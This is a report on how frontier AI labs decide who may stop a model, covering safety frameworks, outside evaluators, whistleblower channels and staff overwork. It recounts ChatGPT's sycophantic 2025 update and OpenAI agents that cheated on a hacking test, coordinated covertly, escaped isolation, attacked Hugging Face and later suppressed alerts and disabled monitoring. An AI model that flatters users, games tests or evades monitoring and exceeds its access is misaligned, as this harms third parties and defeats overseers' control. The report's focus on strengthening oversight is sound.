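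Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, staff may not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. They may use it for safety and security work once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Fixing the wait in advance helps when staff are tired, because nobody has to argue for it at the end of a long project. But the wait is useful only if someone studies the model during those two weeks, and it does not delay the model's release.

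### Google DeepMind gives the decision to councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links safeguards to Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no extra precautions. Under the February 2025 version, tests give an early warning that a model is nearing such a level. The company then prepares a response plan, which a corporate body must review and approve. The framework gives three examples of such bodies: the Google DeepMind AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

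A model that has reached a critical level also cannot be generally released until the "appropriate corporate governance function" finds its safety case adequate. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. A council with this authority can refuse approval, so its approval counts as a sign-off, unlike the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the framework is working, so it may end up overseeing decisions it took part in.

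The councils' decisions are harder to trace to individuals than Anthropic's. The framework introduces the three bodies with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so a reader cannot tell which of them will consider a particular model. It also names no members. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, from April 2025, identified Shane Legg, a co-founder, as leader of the AGI Safety Council and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, as one of two co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council. But a reader cannot tell from a chair's name who attended a meeting or who had read the evidence.

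A council can carry on without a sick member, but Anthropic's process stalls if either of its two signatories is absent, which may tempt a sick executive to sign anyway. However, a fitness rule for Anthropic would be simple to write because it would have to cover only two people and their stand-ins. A rule for a council would have to set a quorum of fit members and a way to confirm it before each vote.

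### What a framework can score for, and what EU rules ask

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks from December 2025 and shows the difference between naming a post and naming a committee. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from established risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. On decision-making, it assesses whether each major risk has an owner and whether a set protocol for go/no-go decisions specifies who decides and on what grounds.

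Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework the highest overall score, 34 per cent. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for risk. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning something similar, and the other eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. The researchers also found it unclear in most of the frameworks who had the final decision or a veto.

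A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The gap between this best-practice score and the median was widest for governance, at 75 against 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from older industries, while some technical methods for analysing AI risk have yet to be developed. The same reasoning applies to fitness for duty, which needs no new science of AI. Fitness for duty is not among the study's six governance headings, which are decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

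The scores are based on companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may differ from practice. They also acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company could therefore score well for describing a risk officer whom everyone ignored, or badly because it wrote little about a forceful one. Anthropic's marks also predate version 3 of its policy, so they don't show whether the rewrite improved matters.

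European rules include much of what the study looks for. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 8 of that chapter, a company must define who is responsible for managing the most serious risks at every level of the organisation, and assign four kinds of responsibility. Overseers, such as a board committee, supervise the whole risk management process. Risk owners, such as a head of research, manage the risks from the models. A chief risk officer or similar officer supports and monitors the risk owners, and an auditor checks that the process works.

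The company must also give these people appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Under a further measure, it should have a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and are independent enough to make unbiased assessments. None of these provisions covers whether the people named are rested, sober or well. The closest is the duty to provide enough staff. A regulator could argue that a risk owner who works every weekend because there is no deputy lacks appropriate resources, but that would stretch the text, and it would not cover an executive who was ill or drunk in a well-staffed department.

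### A name, a date, a number and a stop that works

Two public health and management scholars, a medical researcher and an independent researcher propose a stricter test in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). They argue that companies lose control of AI by delegating it bit by bit until nobody is in a position to refuse. They want labs to state publicly who can stop a system and who answers for letting it go ahead. The answer must identify a person with defined authority, rather than a committee or job title, and give the date the arrangement took effect. It must include a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

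Anthropic would get a mixed result. Its chief executive is a known person, but the policy identifies his co-signatory only by title. The policy has a date, but it does not require the company to publish how many plans its officer has challenged or changed. The postponed training run is some evidence that Anthropic can stop, although no independent observer tested the procedure. Google DeepMind's framework fails to identify a responsible person because it assigns decisions to councils. OpenAI's comes closer because it makes the chief executive responsible unless he delegates.

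Rosenbacke and colleagues want each decision recorded before anyone acts on it. The record should show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether the decision could still be reversed, and, later, what happened. The objector's pay and promotion must not depend on approval. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that left out the objectors' names, so that a junior employee could object without being penalized. The summary would name any decider who overrode a warning.

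They also explain how this can go wrong. If a record leads to no correction or sanction, "the name is decoration". Staff may write down an objection only after the decision, when it can no longer change anything. The company may name someone too junior to matter, or replace that person later to make responsibility harder to trace. Punishing bad results can also distort decisions. A surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients, and an AI executive could avoid blame by blocking everything difficult. They propose judging whether the person considered the evidence and answered warnings in writing, whatever the result.

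Naming the person responsible for a release decision could make them more or less likely to report that they are unfit to make it. Someone who knows they would be named as responsible for a disaster has a reason to hand the decision to a colleague when they feel ill. But they may also hide the illness, because admitting it afterwards would look like admitting guilt. Much would depend on whether the company treated handovers as normal.

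In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that every lab publish how long it took to build each new generation of model and how long an independent team took to check it. They do not claim that checking should take any particular share of the building time. They are concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a lab starts the next model before it has dealt with open questions about the last one. OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Staff who are behind with their reviews are probably also working long hours, so the two published figures might give outsiders an indirect sign of strain, though not of which reviewers were affected.

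### Outsiders can look, and publish, but not refuse

Anthropic's Risk Reports now get a closer outside review than the policy requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

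METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may insist on narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators. Those at the lowest level carry out limited investigations and, unlike METR, need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

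These arrangements followed a dispute over how much control labs should have over what outside reviewers publish. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable say because they feared leaks of trade secrets. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open, and that evaluators may need information the labs consider valuable property in order to judge a risk. The labs still choose their own evaluators, which worries some experts. The access has produced some public disagreement. For example, thezvi summarized one METR review of a Risk Report as questioning the company's methods but agreeing that the risk was low.

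METR's evaluators might learn whether the people approving a release were fit to decide, although neither side has given that as a reason for their presence. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An employee could tell an interviewer that nobody had slept properly before an approval, which an evaluator would be unlikely to learn from the Risk Report. But the evaluators are there to assess models and safety practices, and they would have to think of asking about fitness.

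Rosenbacke and colleagues think an evaluator of this kind is still an auditor. Anthropic has compared its plan to bank supervision, but they point out that a bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor. Supervisors can also move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a shared fund and letting a person outside the chief executive's control halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size. They warn that this could also fail if the contract defined the triggers so narrowly that none ever applied, or if the lab decided who kept the job. People with strong powers may also fail to use them. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its most severe power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

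In October they found no lab that had described an outsider with the power to stop anything. OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors in November, but Altman had promised only to match Anthropic's offer of access, which did not include a power to refuse.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also gives nobody the legal power to stop a release. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, described a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. The auditor can criticise a release, but the company can still go ahead with it.

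Once a general-purpose model is on the market, the European Commission can request under Article 93 of the AI Act that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. This could limit the damage from a mistaken release in Europe, but it would come too late if a model had already escaped its sandbox during training.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would go further, requiring risk assessments before a model is trained, used internally or released. Mynavi News reports that authorities could block any of these steps if the model posed an unacceptable risk, and La Nación reports that authorised third parties could too. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the authorities could extend that wait. Calvin considered an earlier bill drafted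 by Anthropic less demanding. He objected that it would set an enormously high bar for the US government to block a model and would override parts of state law.

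## Two OpenAI failures that staff noticed early

People with the authority to refuse a release or stop a test can use it well only if they hear about problems and take them seriously. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which staff noticed something early and the company carried on. In April 2025, expert testers felt that an update to ChatGPT was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. In May 2026, an internal team saw AI agents communicating and using the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI recognised how serious this was only in July, after agents had broken into another company's systems.

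The two cases show that a warning can fail even when, as far as anyone knows, everybody involved is fit to work. OpenAI's accounts and the outside accounts discussed here contain no mention of anyone being exhausted, ill or intoxicated, so neither case is evidence of impaired staff.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how staff had tested the update and why the company had released it.

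The people deciding whether to release the new version had three kinds of evidence. The first was offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions without real users. These covered topics including maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results "generally looked good". The second was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it.

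Finally, experienced model designers talked to the new version, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy.

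OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against its expert testers' vague concerns. It considered withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it because the trial users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers' judgment.

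The approval rules made that outcome likely. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured problems such as hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. A tester with a bad feeling about the model's personality had no failed test to point to and no veto, and could only try to persuade someone.

The user trial was also a poor check for this fault. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. Staff then judged the trial partly by the same kind of ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn high ratings will also get them in the trial.

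A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the testers' unease should have counted. Suppose that one update in twenty has a serious behavioural flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of flawed updates and 15 per cent of sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a flaw from 5 to about 17 per cent. Good maths scores don't lower it, because a sycophantic model can be just as good at maths. A successful user trial could even raise it. If users like 80 per cent of flawed updates, because they enjoy the flattery, and only 60 per cent of sound ones, a successful trial raises the chance to about 22 per cent, assuming that testers and users react independently of each other. The update would still probably be fine, but the risk would be high enough to justify a few more days finding out what the testers had sensed.

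OpenAI's review does not identify who made the decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely. It also includes two employees' explanations. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company had not built in enough nuance when it used feedback from users.

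OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly, but it could not take back the advice that users had already received. Staff watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday saw clearly that the model was misbehaving. They changed its system message late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules, promising to explicitly approve a model's behaviour at every launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the user trial looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

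Under the new rules, a tester's unease can stop a release, but the review doesn't specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who weighs their impressions against the scores. Somebody still has to hold back a product with good scores because a colleague finds it odd, which is hard to do at the end of a long week. OpenAI cited deception when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which is consistent with the new rules, but in that case its staff could show that the model was worse than its predecessor.

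Some evidence suggests that OpenAI staff were under time pressure before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. Sources inside the company told The Washington Post that it had pushed employees to rush safety testing to meet the launch date, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs*. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI's review of the 2025 update does not mention a deadline, and testers who are rushed are not necessarily impaired.

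### Who saw what before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using agents it had meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

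OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is the main source for what OpenAI's staff knew and when. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an early version of the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The report does not identify the team or state whether its members told anyone else.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The responders therefore knew about the board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

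Late on 4 July the agents' activity made the server unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user and other signs that an intruder had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' access and started a rebuilt version. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time", although its own on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier.

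Agents set up a new board on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alert led responders to unusual activity inside OpenAI. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the break-in. OpenAI thus learned that its own agents had probably been the attackers, 55 days after the internal team's first observation and 23 days after the on-call staff's advice.

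The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also examined the incident, and its brief is the source for the July audit that Rosenbacke and colleagues mention. According to OpenAI's account, staff had two more chances in between, on 27 June and 5 July, which makes the delay harder to excuse. OpenAI attributes the discovery to an alert and the investigation that followed, which may be what the panel means by an audit.

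OpenAI's report suggests that recognition was delayed partly because staff at each point dealt with a narrower problem than the one they had. The on-call staff considered whether to stop one test, the responders in July had a compromised server to repair, and the employees who contacted Hugging Face were worried about OpenAI's data. This was all reasonable, but as far as the report shows, nobody was responsible for asking what the agents were doing overall. An alert about hacking is also easy to explain away when it comes from a hacking test.

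The agents' behaviour also did not clearly fall under any one department. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require specialists from several teams. The company already monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly in models that employees used for coding rather than in research tests like these.

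OpenAI conceded that, with the benefit of hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered ...". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. That account fits 27 June well, since responders had identified the message board and still let the test run. Whether it fits May is less certain, because the team may have raised the matter with someone who took it no further. OpenAI also hasn't published the reasons for the on-call advice, which may have looked sound to the people who gave it.

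METR's investigation can't settle these questions. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents did from 7 July onwards. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the chronology of who knew what relies on OpenAI's own account.

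According to the dates in OpenAI's report, the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, one of them the Independence Day weekend. Staff may have been tired or thinly spread, but OpenAI has not published who was on duty, for how long, or how much they had slept. A well-rested responder who had to decide only whether to stop one test might have given the same advice.

### Alerts, and pauses when nobody answers

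OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. Anyone it pages about a serious alert can end the experiment. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new duty to pause requires responders to pause a test unless they can show that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it, because the activity was real and they couldn't have shown that the alert was false. Someone who is confused or half asleep can follow this rule safely, since being unsure is enough reason to pause.

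Help Net Security reported in August that the duty to pause covered all RL training and all evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. OpenAI later extended the duty to every use of its Astra models with tools. The company estimated that the monitoring increased the computing needed to run the covered models by 20 per cent.

In the technical report, OpenAI also promised clearer rules on passing warnings upwards. It is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which the internal team saw in May. It will also specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Deciding who may approve a restart matters as much as deciding who may pause activity, since OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July without understanding what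 had gone wrong.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying recorded activity from July. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the system knowing what the agents had done. A replay also can't test how a person would have reacted to the alert. Responders did get an alert on 27 June and looked into it.

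On Sunday 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

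These figures measure how quickly somebody started investigating, and neither article gives the time the run stopped. In the summer, staff investigated two alerts and misjudged what they had found, so slow reactions were not the main problem then either. The longer halt in September is probably better evidence of improvement, because this time somebody treated one agent's escape as a reason to doubt the whole system.

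OpenAI is also trying to rely less on people responding to alerts. In August it was working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it paged did not respond within a short time. The Indian Express reported that the guidelines OpenAI published in late September recommend an alert that contacts the on-call person and automatically pauses the run. ITHome notes that OpenAI's Control Room system does not rely on each research job having its own off switch. The system can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction, but a person or another system still has to give that instruction.

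Without an automatic pause, a run stops only if the responder wakes up, reads the alert, understands it, decides to act and gives the right command. A deeply tired person can fail at any of these steps, and the run then continues. An automatic pause stops the run even if the responder sleeps through the alert, so the worst result is some lost computing time or a test that somebody has to repeat.

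An automatic pause protects much less against a responder who wrongly dismisses an alert than against one who never answers. Suppose 100 runs each trigger an alert about a real problem. Nobody answers 10 of the alerts, and responders wrongly dismiss 9 of the other 90. If runs continue unless a person stops them, 19 dangerous runs continue. If runs pause automatically when nobody answers, 9 still continue. Pausing every run as soon as its alert fires would prevent harm while staff investigate, but responders who misjudge the evidence could still restart those 9.

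Frequent pauses may also make misjudgements more common. The guidelines call for monitoring with high recall, meaning that it catches nearly all real problems, but this usually produces more false alarms. Staff who have cleared twenty false alarms in a night may look less carefully at the next one. An automatic pause also needs an alert to trigger it. According to California's attorney general, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

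Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. METR's first investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Channels for staff concerns

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions anyone using a formal channel for raising concerns. The testers in 2025 gave their views through the ordinary route, and the company overruled them. The team that saw the agents in May 2026 may have told a manager or nobody. A formal channel is for employees who have tried the ordinary route without success or are afraid to use it.

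Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and version 2.2 of the policy promised that they could do so anonymously and without retaliation. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people from criticising a company, in ways that would discourage staff from voicing safety concerns in public.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework directs staff who suspect a breach to the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which prohibits retaliation. OpenAI published that policy in 2024, after a public dispute about how it treated critics. In June of that year, nine current and former employees had organised a campaign for better protection of whistleblowers. They accused OpenAI of using aggressive tactics to keep staff quiet, including asking departing employees to sign restrictive agreements. Several current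 employees endorsed the group's open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial.

A group of whistleblowers then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to The Daily Upside, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the payments Congress intended for whistleblowers. Someone bound by such terms could lose money by reporting a danger, even if the company never acted against them.

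California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some employees legal protection. It requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. It may not retaliate against covered employees for taking such concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate.

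These provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. OpenAI's on-call responders would probably qualify, but a designer who tests ChatGPT's personality might not. The danger must also be on the scale of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so the testers' unease about GPT-4o would not have counted. The team that saw the message board might have been covered, but only if its members had already understood what the board could lead to. A senior reviewer's exhaustion would not meet the threshold on its own.

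The timetable is also slow for an emergency. The agents' attack on Hugging Face began 46 days after the internal team's observation, and a report filed on the day of the observation might not have reached the directors until the next quarterly summary. The channel is better suited to a lasting problem, such as a manager who repeatedly overrules warnings.

Outsiders know little about how often staff use any of these channels. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports employees make under the Act. This may show whether employees trust the Act.

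In October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* accused the company of punishing people for raising the alarm. OpenAI did not disclose what the researchers had allegedly shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerned a danger to the public. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the three had tried an internal channel first. SB 53 probably would not protect a disclosure of this kind, because it does not list private safety organisations among its recipients. Whatever the facts, the dismissals may make colleagues more reluctant to speak to anyone outside the company.

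### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describes it as the first suit by a state over these cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. He argues that this created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. The Associated Press reported that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

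The suit blames the company's priorities and, according to published accounts, does not accuse individual employees of being unfit. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and said it was one of at least 80 known incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

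OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. The company had also adopted a framework in September for disclosing incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. No court has yet tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

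Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The observation in May and the alert of 27 June give that claim some support. OpenAI could answer that its leaders did not know what the on-call staff had found, but that would suggest weak oversight. The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case proceeds, the state could ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over the reasoning behind the advice of 27 June and the duty roster for that weekend.

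## Working hours, drug use and fitness rules at AI labs today

Outsiders know little about the working hours or health of the people who approve training runs and releases at AI labs. Staff at several labs have described working 80 hours or more a week, and some of those accounts include executives. The evidence on drug use is almost entirely anecdotal.

### What the labs' published rules cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out who approves a model and on what evidence. None of their approval procedures requires the approver to be rested, sober or well. However, these frameworks deal with models, and a company would normally put rules about alcohol, illness or rest in its code of conduct, employment contracts or on-call policy. Companies keep many of those documents internal, so a lab could have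 a fitness rule that no outsider has seen.

Google has published something close to a fitness rule. For years its public code of conduct has barred employees from drinking in a way that harms their performance. A manager who reasonably suspects that drink or drugs are affecting someone's work can also request a test. The code covers all Google staff, including Google DeepMind's, but it sets no limit on hours and no special standard for people who approve models. Testing also depends on a manager noticing a problem, and Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, who co-chaired one of its safety councils in 2025, has few managers above her.

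Some AI companies publish expectations of long hours. Lovable, a Swedish start-up, promises "Long hours, high pace" in its job descriptions, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter. Fortune (2025) reported that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot". Most of the companies with the strictest demands are start-ups that build products on other companies' models, so their terms are weak evidence of working hours at OpenAI or Anthropic.

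Someone with inside access, such as METR's team at Anthropic, could learn a great deal by asking who signs when the Responsible Scaling Officer is ill.

### Who reports 80-hour weeks

Most of the published figures for the leading labs come from two news investigations. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. Mint reprinted the article as *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025). Several researchers compared their situation to war. The executives' hours matter here because senior leaders give the final approvals. According to a longer extract in JL's blog post *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results* (2025), the pace was concentrated among people improving the core models or turning new abilities into products. Some start-ups had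 written weeks of more than 80 hours into employment contracts.

The BBC interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in August 2026. Some from OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long development pushes of more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). A former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, often going in at weekends to catch up or check that nothing had broken. They also described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. An employee who fears such a review is unlikely to tell a manager that they are too tired to work. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC.

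These are anecdotes from people who agreed to talk to reporters, including some who had already left their jobs. They may have remembered their worst weeks most clearly. Many other articles repeat the same two investigations without adding evidence. Still, the two investigations took place ten months apart and found similar hours, so one unusually overworked team probably doesn't explain the findings.

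Long hours also don't prove that someone is short of sleep. A person who works 90 hours a week has about 11 hours a day left, enough for eight hours of sleep and three for meals, travel, washing and family. At 100 hours a week, they would have less than two hours a day left after eight hours of sleep. A few people may manage this for a week or two, but anyone with children or a long commute will probably start to sleep less.

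More systematic data exists, but none of it measures hours worked at a frontier lab. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) cites figures from Ramp, a corporate card company, showing a rise in weekend takeaway orders in San Francisco. That suggests more people were working on Saturdays, but it doesn't show how long they worked or what they did. According to Axios, the 100-hour weeks were limited to a small group of highly paid experts.

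Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a technology company with 200 employees. According to Digital Trends' *Tech giants are gaga over AI, but employees say the AI race*, staff who used generative AI worked faster, took on more and worked during time they had previously spent on breaks, often without a manager asking them to. One of the researchers told Laura Counts, of the university's business school, that employees described a feeling of momentum while using the tools. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. If lab staff react the same way, they may tell a manager they feel better in the middle of a launch than they would say a week later.

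OpenAI has suggested that companies try a 32-hour week where AI reduces routine work. A former OpenAI employee told the BBC that the company had not tried a four-day week while they were there.

### Seven weeks to launch Codex

The most detailed account of an OpenAI launch is Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), which describes how a team of about 17 people built Codex, a tool that writes software, in seven weeks. French-Owen, who enjoyed the launch, worked until 11 or midnight on most nights, got up with a newborn at 5:30 and was back in the office at 7. That left at most six and a half hours for sleep, and often less. He also worked most weekends.

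The night before the launch, five members of the team stayed up until four in the morning to deploy the software. They were back in the office for the announcement at eight, so they must have had less than four hours' sleep when they switched the product on.

French-Owen's account shows that the people carrying out a release can be exhausted when a new problem is most likely to appear. If one had appeared at 7:30 that morning, they would have had to recognise it and persuade somebody to cancel a livestream. He doesn't say who approved the launch or when, so someone well rested may have approved it days earlier.

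His account is more convincing because he had no grievance. He called the launch one of the highlights of his career and said he had left without personal drama. He also warned against generalising from his account, because some teams at OpenAI were "sprinting flat-out all the time" while others looked after large training runs or worked at a steadier pace.

Outside testers of the models also report strain. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had gone on sick leave because of stress. According to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of that report, staff suffered from tight schedules for testing unreleased models and from worry about the technology. A former employee said believing you are working on the world's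 most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

Sick leave does some good, because unwell people stop working. But it also leaves fewer experienced testers to meet the same deadlines, and those who remain may fall ill next.

### Anecdotes about drugs

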